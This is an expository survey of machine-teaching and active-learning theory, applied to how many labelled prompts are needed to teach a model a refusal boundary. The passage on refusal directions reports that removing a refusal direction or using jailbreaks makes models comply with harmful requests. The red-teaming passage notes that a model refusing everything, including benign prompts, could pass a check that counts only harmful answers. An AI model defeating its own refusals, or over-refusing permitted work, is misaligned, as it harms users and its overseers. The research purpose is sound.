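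Suppose that, in a version of this 2018 paper's class, a boundary may refuse up to three of the 1,000 prompts. Without a default, specifying "refuse exactly these two" takes all 1,000 labels, because the curator must show both refusals and show that none of the other 998 prompts is a third. Recursive teaching first removes the boundaries with three refusals, using three examples each, and then those with two, one and none. The RTD is 3, the same as the VC dimension.

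Simon restates an equivalent formula that helps to find lower limits. Each subclass of C has an easiest boundary, the one with the lowest specification number, and the RTD is the highest of these numbers across all subclasses. Among the monotone rules on four features, 64 boundaries refuse every type with three or more features, answer every type with fewer than two, and differ only in which of the six two-feature types they refuse. Each of these 64 takes six examples to tell apart from the others, so the RTD of the monotone rules is at least 6. It is also at most 6, because a learner that answers by default never needs more than six refusals to learn a monotone rule on four features. The teaching dimension of these rules is 10.

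### Preference-based teaching

*Preference-based Teaching* (2017) makes the order explicit. The teacher and the learner share a preference relation on the concept class, which must be acyclic. To specify a boundary c, the curator needs a prompt from the disagreement set Δ(r) only for each rival r that does not rank below c. If the relation is empty, so that no boundary ranks above any other, the definition reduces to the ordinary teaching set.

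The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest boundary under the best possible preference order. In the single-exception class, the best order ranks "refuse nothing" first. That boundary then needs no examples and every other boundary needs one, so the dimension is 1. It cannot be 0, because a learner given no examples would always adopt the same boundary.

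The recursive and preference-based dimensions are always equal on finite classes, but they can differ when there are infinitely many boundaries. Suppose severity scores can be any rational number, and each boundary refuses every score at or above some rational cut-off q. However close to q the curator places an answered example, another cut-off between the two also fits. No boundary therefore has a finite teaching set, so recursive teaching has no first layer to remove, even though the VC dimension is 1. Moran and colleagues use the mirror image of this class to show that a low VC dimension doesn't guarantee finite teaching sets. But if the learner adopts the highest cut-off that fits, a single example with score q, labelled "refuse", is enough.

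A model may not have the best possible order. In the single-exception class, an order that ranks "refuse nothing" last raises the number of examples needed from 1 to 1,000. Developers therefore need to know which order their training procedure actually follows. For some simple procedures, this can be derived mathematically. The next section covers one example, regularised linear learners, which favour small weights.

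A model's preferences can also depend on where training starts. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) describes a learner whose preferences depend on its current boundary as well as on the version space. Suppose a model refuses only prompt 437, keeps its boundary until an example contradicts it, and then adopts "refuse nothing" if that fits the examples. One example, prompt 437 labelled "answer", makes it refuse nothing. A curator who doesn't know which prompt the model refuses may have to try all 1,000. In the paper's setup, the teacher sees the learner's new boundary after every update and can therefore choose the right prompt. Developers can get partial feedback on the boundary by running the model on test prompts between rounds of training.

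### Private codes and the ban on collusion

A learner's preferences can greatly reduce the number of examples, and a curator might try to reduce it further by agreeing with the learner on a private code of the kind that Goldman and Kearns ruled out. In the version Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, prompt i stands for boundary i, so every boundary takes one example.

Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed the most widely used rule against such codes in 1996. Let T(c) be the examples the teacher gives for boundary c. The rule requires that these examples be labeled correctly, and that a learner that identifies c from T(c) still identifies it when any other correctly labeled examples are added.

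A code breaks this rule when one dataset contains the messages for two different boundaries. Suppose the curator and the learner agree that prompt 5 stands for the severity cut-off at 700 and prompt 6 for the cut-off at 800. Both prompts get the label "answer" under either cut-off. A dataset containing both prompts with that label therefore includes the complete message for each cut-off and fits both. The rule would require the learner to return 700 and 800 at once.

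Preferences pass the test. If c ranks above every other boundary that fits the curator's examples, further correct examples can only rule out some of those other boundaries, so c still fits and still ranks first.

This difference matters because developers combine refusal examples from many sources. A curator's dataset may be a small part of the total, and a preference the model really has will still apply when someone adds more correctly labelled prompts.

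The Goldman–Mathias rule still allows some convenient assumptions. A curator could assume that the learner already ranks the intended boundary first, so no examples are needed. This assumption satisfies the rule but doesn't explain how the model acquired the boundary. Preference-based teaching limits such assumptions by requiring the same preference order for every boundary in the class. For an actual model, the curator needs evidence of the preference, such as the model's behaviour on prompts that nobody has labelled for it.

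### Non-clashing teaching

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples could suffice if the Goldman–Mathias rule were the only restriction. Their answer is non-clashing teaching, which assigns a set of examples to each boundary so that no two boundaries clash. Two boundaries clash if each fits the examples assigned to the other. The non-clashing teaching dimension (NCTD) is the smallest number k for which some non-clashing assignment uses at most k examples per boundary.

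They proved that a successful learner obeying the rule exists exactly when the assignment is non-clashing. Given a dataset, the learner looks for a boundary that fits the data and whose assigned examples all appear in it. If two boundaries qualified, each would fit the other's assigned examples, so they would clash. A non-clashing assignment therefore leaves at most one candidate. Conversely, if two boundaries clash, both fit their combined examples, and the rule would require the learner to return both.

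In the single-exception class, the curator assigns each boundary that refuses a prompt one example, which is that prompt labelled "refuse". The boundary that refuses prompt 437, for instance, gets prompt 437 with that label. The curator assigns no examples to "refuse nothing", which is inconsistent with every example labelled "refuse" and so doesn't clash with any other boundary. The NCTD is therefore 1, the same as the recursive and preference-based dimensions.

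The NCTD can be lower than the other two because it allows circular preferences. Suppose a developer can switch refusal on or off separately for weapons and fraud, which gives four policies. Ordinary, recursive and preference-based teaching all need two examples, one per topic. The following assignment uses only one example for each policy.

| Intended policy | Its single example | Other policy that also fits |
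|---|---|---|
| answer both topics | a weapons prompt, "answer" | refuse fraud only |
| refuse fraud only | a fraud prompt, "refuse" | refuse both topics |
| refuse both topics | a weapons prompt, "refuse" | refuse weapons only |
| refuse weapons only | a fraud prompt, "answer" | answer both topics |

No two policies clash, because in every pair at least one policy fails to fit the other's example. For instance, "refuse fraud only" fits the example for "answer both topics", but "answer both topics" does not fit the example for "refuse fraud only". Kirkpatrick and colleagues give an equivalent class in which every example is positive.

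The last row shows why a curator shouldn't plan around this number. After seeing one fraud prompt labelled "answer", the learner would have to start refusing weapons prompts. The assignment obeys the formal rule, but it works only for a learner designed around it. The NCTD is best read as a lower bound, for the whole class, on any scheme that obeys the Goldman–Mathias rule.

For twelve independent topics, the curator can group the topics into six pairs and use the table once for each pair, which takes six examples instead of twelve. No method can average fewer than six examples per policy. There are 4,096 policies, and 24,576 pairs of policies differ on exactly one topic. In each of these pairs, at least one policy needs an example from the topic on which they differ, and each example in a policy's set serves only one pair. The policies therefore need at least 24,576 examples in total, an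 average of six each.

Under this definition, one example per boundary is enough for every class of up to five boundaries, as Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) prove in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. For larger classes, the best assignment can be hard to find. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that deciding whether the RTD is 1 takes linear time, while deciding whether the NCTD is 1 is NP-hard. Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) add in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, the running time must grow exponentially in the worst case.

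### How the numbers relate to the VC dimension

The single-exception class has a VC dimension d of 1 but a teaching dimension of 1,000. Recursive teaching removes this kind of gap. Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that every finite class with d = 1 contains a boundary that one example specifies, so the RTD of such a class is at most 1. A class is closed under intersection if, for any two of its boundaries, it also contains the one that refuses exactly what both refuse. Every class with this property, including the class of monotone rules, has an RTD of at most d. Simon found that the RTD equals d or d − 1 for two families of classes built from graphs.

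Some classes have an RTD above d. Kuhlmann constructed classes in which the RTD is one and a half times d. *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) raised the ratio to 5/3 with a family of classes whose VC dimension is 3k and RTD is 5k. In these classes, some boundary takes more than d examples even in the best order. Such classes may be unusual, since Hu and colleagues report that a large class drawn at random almost always has an RTD below d.

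Nobody knows whether the ratio has a limit. Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether the RTD is always at most a constant times d. The best general bound, from Hu and colleagues, is quadratic:

RTD(C) ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The proof only needs to find one boundary in every class that takes few examples to specify, because removing boundaries never raises the VC dimension and the same argument then applies to whatever remains. On x prompts, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (ex/d)^d patterns of labels, where e is about 2.718. Once x reaches about 4.72d, this is no more than 1.718^x of the 2^x possible patterns. Hu and colleagues then fix the labels of a small group of prompts so that as few boundaries as possible, but at least one, are consistent with those labels. These boundaries satisfy a similar limit on x − 1 prompts. Each step uses a number of examples roughly proportional to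 x, so adding up the steps from x = 4.72d down to 1 gives a total proportional to d².

The formula's constants make it a poor estimate of how many examples are needed. For twelve independent topics, it gives an upper bound of about 5,626 examples, though 12 are enough. For d = 2, Chen and colleagues had already proved an upper bound of 6, and the worst known class needs 3. The theorem is useful because its bound doesn't grow with the number of prompts or boundaries. A halving argument, in which each label removes at least half of the remaining boundaries, gives a bound of log₂|C|, which grows with the number of boundaries.

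Compton and colleagues showed in 2025 that smaller steps would not improve the proof, because a greedy method that fixes one label at a time can do no better in general than the halving argument. Their example arranges rectangles in the plane in N levels, each containing more than twice as many rectangles as all lower levels together. At each step, the method eliminates the most rectangles by marking the centre of the highest remaining level as outside the rectangle, which removes that level and leaves the others. The method therefore uses at least N examples, although some rectangles in the top level need only three, with one point at the level's centre marked inside and two well-chosen points marked outside. The VC dimension is at most 4 however large N becomes.

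When each group contains at least two labels and at most a small fraction of d, the greedy method can still need a number of examples that grows with log log |C|. These results concern the method of proof and don't contradict the conjectured linear bound, because the classes that Compton and colleagues built all contain boundaries with small teaching sets.

For non-clashing teaching, the conjectured bound is d. Bhore and colleagues describe whether any class has an NCTD above d as a key open question, and Khazaliya and Kuske still called the general problem open in October 2026. They settled it for one family of classes built from planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn flat with no crossing lines. Each concept in this family consists of one node and its direct neighbours, and two examples are always enough to teach it.

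Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof for all finite classes, but the proof contains an error. One of its lemmas implies that every class of VC dimension d has a boundary that d examples can specify. The classes with an RTD above d refute that lemma, because each contains a subclass in which even the easiest boundary takes more than d examples. The conjecture could still be true.

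Sample compression is a related problem in which a scheme keeps a few examples from a labelled set, and a fixed procedure must use them to recover every label in the set. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that O(d² log² d) examples and a short string of extra bits are always enough. The previous general bound was exponential in d. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof for about $344, and the researchers then simplified it. The theorem does not bound the size of a teaching set, because the recovered rule has to be right only on the original examples. The rule may also lie outside the class. For schemes that must return a member of the class, Chernikov (2026) proves only an exponential bound in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. In the single-exception class, for example, a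 scheme can keep none of 999 prompts labelled "answer" and still recover their labels with the rule "refuse nothing". That rule is wrong if the intended boundary refuses the one prompt missing from the sample.

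## Teaching a known and an unknown training algorithm

A training algorithm settles which boundary a learner adopts when several fit the examples. A curator who knows the algorithm can therefore work out what any dataset would produce, and look for the smallest one that produces the intended boundary. The search is an optimisation with two levels. On the inner level, the learner trains on a dataset D and arrives at weights A(D). On the outer level, the curator chooses D:

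minimise |D| over all datasets D for which A(D) = θ*,

where θ* stands for the target weights. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, replaces the strict condition with a trade-off:

minimise loss(A(D), θ*) + effort(D).

The loss measures how far the trained learner is from the target, and the effort measures how much work it takes to provide the examples. The ordinary teaching dimension is the special case where the learner treats all boundaries in its version space as equally likely and every example takes the same small effort. If examples take enough effort, the best dataset is empty. Zhu calls the teacher in this setting "almost omnipotent", because it knows the target, the concept class and how the learner reacts to every dataset.

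### Two examples for a linear boundary

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, solve the problem for linear learners, which refuse an input x when its weighted score w·x + b is positive. Here w lists the weights, and the offset b sets the cut-off. Training minimises

(sum of the losses on the examples) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, with strength λ, so the learner prefers small weights among boundaries that fit equally well. For a support vector machine (SVM), small weights mean a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. On a continuous scale, an SVM puts its cut-off halfway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels. Two such examples at equal distances from the intended cut-off therefore fix it exactly, however far apart they are, whereas a learner with no preference among the boundaries that fit would need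 infinitely many.

The table gives Liu and Zhu's results for SVMs and two other common learners. Ridge regression fits numerical labels by least squares, and logistic regression estimates the probability of each label.

| Learner | Exact weights, no offset | Exact weights, with offset | Boundary only, no offset | Boundary only, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
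| SVM | ⌈λ‖w‖²⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/0.557⌉ | 1 | 2 |

(The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In the third column, the entries for SVMs and logistic regression may be one too high because of rounding.)

Ridge regression needs so few examples because its labels can be any number. Without an offset, one example is enough, because its position gives the direction of the target weights and its label sets their length. SVMs and logistic regression are trained on only yes/no labels, and each example can counteract only a limited part of the penalty on large weights. If λ‖w‖² is 5 and there is no offset, teaching the exact weights takes five copies of the same example for an SVM and 18 for logistic regression.

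A refusal boundary is less demanding, because doubling all the weights and the offset leaves every verdict unchanged. The curator can aim for weights small enough that one example on each side will do. Suppose reviewers score each prompt for specificity, u, and harmful intent, v, and the intended rule refuses when u + 2v is at least 12. The curator can build a minimal set for an SVM as follows:

1. Pick any point on the boundary, such as u = 4, v = 4.
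2. Move away from it at right angles to the boundary, by the same distance in both directions. The perpendicular direction is (1, 2), so one step each way gives (5, 6) and (3, 2).
3. Label (5, 6) "refuse" and (3, 2) "answer".

The SVM then learns weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and an offset of −2.4, which give the two examples scores of +1 and −1. Every other boundary that separates them by this much needs larger weights. The construction works for λ up to 10. With a stronger penalty, the curator has to move the examples further apart, until the squared distance between them is at least 2λ.

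The curator needs two examples regardless of the number of features, because two points have only one perpendicular bisector in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 features, the VC dimension is 1,001, but the curator still needs only two examples.

### Knowing the algorithm and placing the examples

These tiny numbers assume that the curator knows the training algorithm and can place examples anywhere in the learner's feature space. A small case separates the effects of these assumptions. Suppose a rule refuses any prompt that has at least two of the yes/no features A, B and C. Distinguishing this rule from all other linear threshold rules takes six examples, with AB, AC and BC refused and A, B and C answered. An SVM with a weak enough penalty needs only two, ABC refused and a prompt with no features answered, because it places the boundary halfway between them, at one and a half features.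 Knowing the algorithm therefore saves four examples even when the curator can use only the eight possible types of prompt.

Other rules need free placement too. An SVM can't learn "refuse A together with B or C" from any two types, because a pair of types produces equally strong weights on every feature where they differ, and this rule needs more weight on A than on B or C.

Anthony explains geometrically why a learner with no preference needs at least n + 1 examples. The weights and cut-off of a rule form a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions, and each label confines that point to one side of a plane. The points that produce the intended rule fill a cone with at least n + 1 flat faces, and the curator needs one example for each face. An SVM doesn't need an example for every face, because it picks a single point from whatever region the examples leave.

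Curators who choose from collected data have even less freedom. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) note that an ideal pair of examples for teaching an SVM always exists in principle, but that a given dataset is unlikely to contain one.

### Refusal directions inside language models

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in activation space controlled refusal in the models they tested. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal were just a threshold along this direction, it would look like a linear boundary that two examples could teach.

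Later work has complicated that account. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark paper on safety in many languages, reviews two of the main results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat refusals) makes it comply.

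Different reasons for refusing also have different directions in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts, covering matters such as hate speech, professional advice, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. For each set, it subtracted the average activations of 32 benign prompts from those of 32 prompts that the model should refuse or otherwise not comply with. The resulting directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect, raising correct refusals and over-refusals together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

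Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused on safety grounds but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more tightly for topic and wording. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each with one request that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a minimally edited, answerable version of each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed best. A simple classifier trained on the activations for the safety prompts also separated the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier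 trained on the knowledge prompts separated the safety prompts with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Examples of one kind of refusal may therefore be of little use for locating the boundary of another kind, though this experiment tested classifiers, not further training of the models.

None of these findings lets a curator teach a refusal boundary with two prompts, because the curator chooses only the words, and the model's layers determine the resulting activations. An ideal pair would differ only along the intended direction, but even a small edit to a prompt can also change its topic, tone or grammar. Suppose the difference between the two prompts' activations has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the intended direction. An SVM would then learn a boundary tilted 60 degrees from the intended one. If activations were spread evenly in all directions around a point where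 the two boundaries cross, the learned boundary would misclassify a third of them.

Averaging over many pairs can cancel some of these accidental differences, which is why Joad and colleagues used 64 prompts for each direction. But they were measuring a direction that already existed. Fine-tuning to create or move a boundary also changes the layers that determine each prompt's position, so the positions shift during training.

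*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a simpler form of this mismatch, in which the teacher and the learner describe the same items by different features. The teacher regularly tests the learner to estimate its state and uses the answers to choose the next examples. The paper proves that this can make the learner converge faster than ordinary training does.

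### What a curator can do without knowing the learner

A curator who neither knows the learner nor tests it may have to label every prompt. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with prompts that have several numerical scores. Suppose there are three scores and the learner uses only one, but the curator doesn't know which. The harmful prompts have scores (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), the benign ones have the same scores with minus signs, and the intended cut-off is zero. If the curator knew that the learner used the first score, labeling the two prompts nearest the cut-off, at 1 and −1, would be enough. Otherwise, the curator has to label all six. If (1, 2, 3) were left out, a learner that uses the first score could set its cut-off at 1.5 and answer that prompt. With 500 scores, the same construction has 1,000 prompts and all of them need labels, although two would be enough if the curator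 knew which score the learner used.

Being slightly wrong about the concept class can increase the number of examples needed just as much. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The paper considers a slightly larger network, with six more coordinates in its activations and one more attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. This network can copy any function of the smaller one but override its output whenever t chosen input bits match a particular pattern. There are 2^t such patterns, and each example rules out the override for only one. With 30 bits, ruling out every override takes more than a billion examples, even if far fewer would have singled out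 the same function in the smaller class.

This bound applies to a learner that might adopt any function that fits the examples, and ordinary training may seldom produce such overrides. Still, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, and some that made no errors in extensive checks did make errors on a larger test. Different models often failed on different inputs.

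### Teaching by counterexample

Dasgupta and colleagues get much better results by letting the curator test the learner. Their method uses a fixed pool of m prompts and assumes that the learner's class has at most N boundaries, including the intended one. It works as follows:

1. Give each prompt a weight of 1/m and a random threshold, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate ln(N/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure.
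2. Check the learner's current boundary on the whole pool and list its mistakes. If there are none, stop.
3. Double the weights of the misclassified prompts, and repeat until those weights add up to at least 1.
4. Whenever a prompt's weight first passes its threshold, add that prompt to the training set with the correct label.
5. Let the learner retrain on all the examples so far, and return to step 2.

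Prompts that successive boundaries get wrong gain weight fastest, so they are the most likely to become examples. If the smallest teaching set has t prompts, the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t log₂(2m)) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

The proof uses the smallest teaching set, although the curator never finds it. Every wrong boundary misclassifies at least one of the set's t prompts, so each round of doubling doubles the weight of at least one of them. Each weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2m) times, and there can be at most t log₂(2m) rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to the total weight of the pool, and the expected number of new examples is at most ln(N/δ) times the weight added.

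For the severity scale with 1,000 prompts, t is 2, and with 95% confidence the learner needs at most about 227 examples and 21 rounds of retraining. With a million prompts, it needs at most about 720 examples. These limits hold even if the learner chooses the least helpful boundary consistent with its examples.

The method reduces the number of training examples but not the amount of checking, because the curator has to know the correct label of every prompt in the pool to recognise the learner's mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the curator can't skip any prompt, since the learner's class might contain a boundary that differs from the intended one only on that prompt.

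In the experiments, the savings depended heavily on the data. On 4,000 artificial points in two crescent shapes, an SVM trained on 19 chosen points came within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. The method chose the points in five batches, and the first two points brought accuracy above 75%. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method needed 4,445 images.

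### Counterexamples and red-teaming

Developers do something similar when they red-team a model, which means trying to provoke failures, and then retrain it on some of the failures they find. However, the guarantee does not carry over to this process.

Red-teamers sample from an open-ended range of prompts, so a round with no failures is weaker evidence than a full check of a finite pool that finds none. The method also assumes that the learner continues to fit every earlier example, but a fine-tuned model may lose an old behaviour as it learns a new one. Developers can test for this by rerunning the old prompts after each round.

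The list of mistakes in step 2 includes both over-refusals and harmful answers. If red-teamers report only harmful answers, a model that refuses everything will pass. They therefore need to search for benign prompts that the model wrongly refuses, as well as for successful attacks.

The method also uses only selected failures. Red-teamers who find one successful attack can easily write hundreds of variations, but if these all expose the same flaw, one might be enough to remove it. A practical way to choose among failures is to prioritize prompts that several successive versions of the model get wrong.

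*Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) relaxes two of the assumptions. It allows the intended boundary to lie outside the learner's class, in which case the teacher aims for the best available approximation. It also proves better bounds for learners that prefer a new boundary close to their current one, or that choose at random among those that fit the examples. The first kind of learner is probably more relevant to fine-tuning, which usually starts from an existing model and changes it in small steps.

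### Learners that misapply the examples

So far, the learner has always been able to tell whether a boundary fits an example. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, drop this assumption by giving the learner some probability of error each time it checks a rule against an example. A naive learner discards a rule after one apparent conflict, so a single error can permanently eliminate the correct rule. A prudent learner chooses the rule that seems to fit the most examples.

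Their worked example can be applied to refusals. Policy P refuses prompt 1 and answers prompt 2. Policy Q, the intended one, does the reverse. The learner has a 10% chance of misjudging what each policy implies for prompt 1, and a 20% chance for prompt 2. With prompt 2 as the only example, the learner correctly accepts Q and rejects P with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With prompt 1 instead, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Without errors, either prompt would be a complete teaching set, but with these error rates prompt 1 is better because the learner misjudges it less often.

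Using both prompts raises the prudent learner's chance of success to about 0.89 but lowers the naive learner's to about 0.71, because the naive learner can also discard Q by mistake on the second example. Telle and colleagues prove that further examples never hurt the prudent learner if its error rate on each example is below one half and the same for every rule.

They then tested GPT-5-nano, a small language model, with its reasoning set to a minimum. The possible rules were "multiples of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The researchers first measured how often the model misjudged whether each k divides each number up to 1,000. Next they gave it a number divisible by only one of the five and asked which one. For numbers on which the model had made few divisibility errors, it chose the right rule at least 90% of the time. For other numbers, it often chose wrong more than half the time, and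 for some it always did.

Choosing clear examples worked less well when the model had to combine two of them. The model should infer "multiples of 7" when told that its rule covers 35 but not 660, since 5 divides both numbers, but it got this wrong in 64% of attempts. Two methods for selecting clear examples kept errors to 2% or less with single numbers, but with pairs the error rates ranged from 39% to 100%. Stronger models made almost no errors in checking divisibility, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The general problem may persist in refusal policies, where terms such as "targeted manipulation" are harder to apply than division.

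Errors of this kind are a reason not to place every example as close to the boundary as possible. Zhu's formula leads to the same conclusion for a learner that struggles to tell similar items apart. If the effort of teaching a cut-off is c divided by the distance between the two examples, the best pair is a distance c apart.

### Orderings taught in a prompt

GPT-5-nano was learning in context, from examples in its prompt and without any change to its weights. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) calculates how many examples such a prompt needs to convey an ordering. The paper's results are mathematical, and it includes no tests on models.

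Suppose a developer wants a model to rank n kinds of harm by severity, and each example states whether one harm ranks at or below another. If the harms form a single chain, n − 1 examples are enough, one for each pair of neighbours, and the other comparisons follow. If no two harms are comparable, the prompt must contain n(n − 1) examples, because the developer has to deny each possible comparison separately, in both directions. Ten harms therefore take nine examples if they form a chain and 90 if none are comparable. Ansari and colleagues prove that every other ordering needs fewer examples than the incomparable set.

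A prompt with fewer examples can leave some comparisons undetermined. Suppose it states that fraud ranks at or below violence but not at or below harassment. Violence then cannot rank at or below harassment, because if it did, fraud would too. But harassment may or may not rank at or below violence. Ansari and colleagues went through all 219 possible orderings of four items, each with 12 such comparisons. Even with 11 of the 12 given, the last remained undetermined in about 45% of cases on average.

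Many of these examples are needed because comparisons have to be denied one at a time. If the prompt includes a statement that its list of direct rankings is complete, the chain still takes n − 1 examples, but the set with no comparable items takes none.

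## How many labels a learner needs when it chooses the questions

The counterexample method from the previous section keeps the training set small, but it requires a curator who already knows the correct label of every prompt in the pool. Active learning reduces the number of prompts that need labels. Developers collect unlabelled prompts, the learner picks one, a reviewer labels it, and the learner uses that label to pick the next. On the severity scale, ten questions were enough to find the cut-off among 1,000 prompts. For other boundaries, the learner may need hundreds of questions, even where a curator could specify the boundary with four examples.

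### Asking only where surviving boundaries disagree

The simplest general method is CAL, named after David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner, who published it in 1994. It works directly on the version space:

1. Take the next prompt from the pool, in random order.
2. Check whether all the boundaries in the version space give it the same label.
3. If they do, accept that label without asking. If they don't, ask a reviewer and remove every boundary that the answer contradicts.

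In *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, Hanneke (2011) describes this as the least one could expect of an active learner. The learner never asks for a label it could infer, but it does not look for informative prompts. It gives the same priority to a prompt that one surviving boundary in a thousand classifies differently from the rest as to a prompt that splits those boundaries evenly.

Even so, the savings can be large. On the severity scale, any learner that fits its examples needs 369 random examples to reach 1% error with 95% confidence. A CAL learner looks at the same 369 prompts but asks about no more than 12 of them on average. The i-th prompt needs a label only if it lies closer to the cut-off than every earlier prompt on its side. At most two of the first i prompts are the closest on their side, and each of the i prompts is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that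 the i-th prompt needs a label is at most 2/i. Adding these chances over 369 prompts gives just under 12. For 0.1% error, the learner looks at ten times as many prompts but needs only about five more labels.

### The disagreement coefficient

How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving boundaries get closer to the intended one. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this. Let B(c, r) be the set of boundaries that differ from the intended boundary c on at most a share r of prompts, and let DIS(B(c, r)) be the prompts on which at least two of them disagree. Then

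θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(c, r))) / r,

where P is the probability that a random prompt falls in the region. For a single cut-off, θ is 2. Cut-offs that differ from the true one on a share r of prompts can lie on either side of it, so together they disagree over a share 2r.

For a class of VC dimension d and an accepted error rate ε, the two rates are, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors,

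- random examples: d / ε
- CAL: θ × d × log(1/ε).

The proof tracks how the region of disagreement shrinks. Roughly θd labels from that region are enough to bring every surviving boundary so close to the intended one that, by the definition of θ, the surviving boundaries disagree on at most half of the old region. After log₂(1/ε) batches of this size, the region contains less than a fraction ε of all prompts, and the surviving boundaries can make errors only there.

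The explicit constants in Hanneke's theorem are loose. For the single cut-off with 1% error and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees success with about 1,970 labels, more than the 369 needed with random examples. The advantage of choosing the questions appears at lower error rates. For one error in a million, the theorem guarantees success with about 5,760 labels, while the random learner needs about 3.7 million.

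The coefficient θ depends on both the class and which prompts are common. For linear boundaries through the centre of a sphere, with prompts spread evenly over its surface, Hanneke gives a range for θ of (π/4)√d to π√d, or about 8 to 31 when d, the number of features, is 100. If traffic changes but no kind of prompt becomes more than twice or less than half as common as before, θ changes by a factor of four at most.

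### The extended teaching dimension

Exact identification needs a measure that doesn't depend on how common each prompt is. Tibor Hegedüs proposed one in 1995 by extending the teaching dimension. In the wording of Beros and colleagues, a specifying set for a function f is a set of prompts on which at most one boundary in the class agrees with f. When f belongs to the class, this is a teaching set without its labels. The extended teaching dimension (XTD) is the number of prompts a specifying set needs for the hardest f, which can be any labelling, including one outside the class.

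Functions outside the class matter because the learner doesn't know in advance what the answers will be. If Q is the number of questions that the best questioning strategy needs in the worst case, then

max(XTD, log₂|C|) ≤ Q ≤ XTD × log₂|C|.

*From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) states the lower bound in terms of XTD. Suppose the answers follow the hardest f as long as some boundary in the class fits them. Until the prompts the learner has asked about form a specifying set, at least two boundaries still fit, so the learner cannot tell which is right. The other part of the lower bound holds because each answer has only two possible values.

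Hegedüs obtained the upper bound with a halving method. The learner gives each prompt the label that most of the surviving boundaries assign to it, and calls the resulting labeling f. It then asks for the labels of the prompts in a specifying set for f. If every answer matches f, at most one boundary is left. If any answer differs from f, that answer alone rules out at least half of the surviving boundaries.

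The table compares a curator's count with the learner's for four classes, three of them from earlier sections.

| Concept class | Teaching dimension | Extended teaching dimension | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cut-off among 1,000 prompts | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| a separate switch for each of twelve topics | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 policies, each with a signature prompt and a four-digit binary code | 1 | 4 | 4 |
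| exactly one refusal among 1,000 prompts | 1 | 999 | 999 |

In the last row, a curator only needs to show the one refused prompt. The learner has to search for it, and in the worst case gets the label "answer" 999 times. The hardest function here is "refuse nothing", which is outside the class. Each policy in the third row also has one refused signature prompt, but the learner can ignore the signatures and ask about the four prompts that carry the code.

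### The star number

Hanneke adapted Hegedüs's measure, the extended teaching dimension (XTD), in 2007 to learners that accept a small error rate. Such a learner only has to label a large enough random sample correctly, so the relevant count is the largest XTD of the class on any sample of m prompts. Boundaries that label every prompt in the sample the same way count as one.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found a simpler description of this quantity. A central boundary, s prompts and s rival boundaries form a star if each rival disagrees with the central boundary on exactly one of the prompts, and no two rivals disagree with it on the same prompt. The star number of a class is the number of prompts in its largest star. If the labels on a star's prompts match the central boundary, each label rules out only one rival, so the learner has to ask about nearly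 all the prompts.

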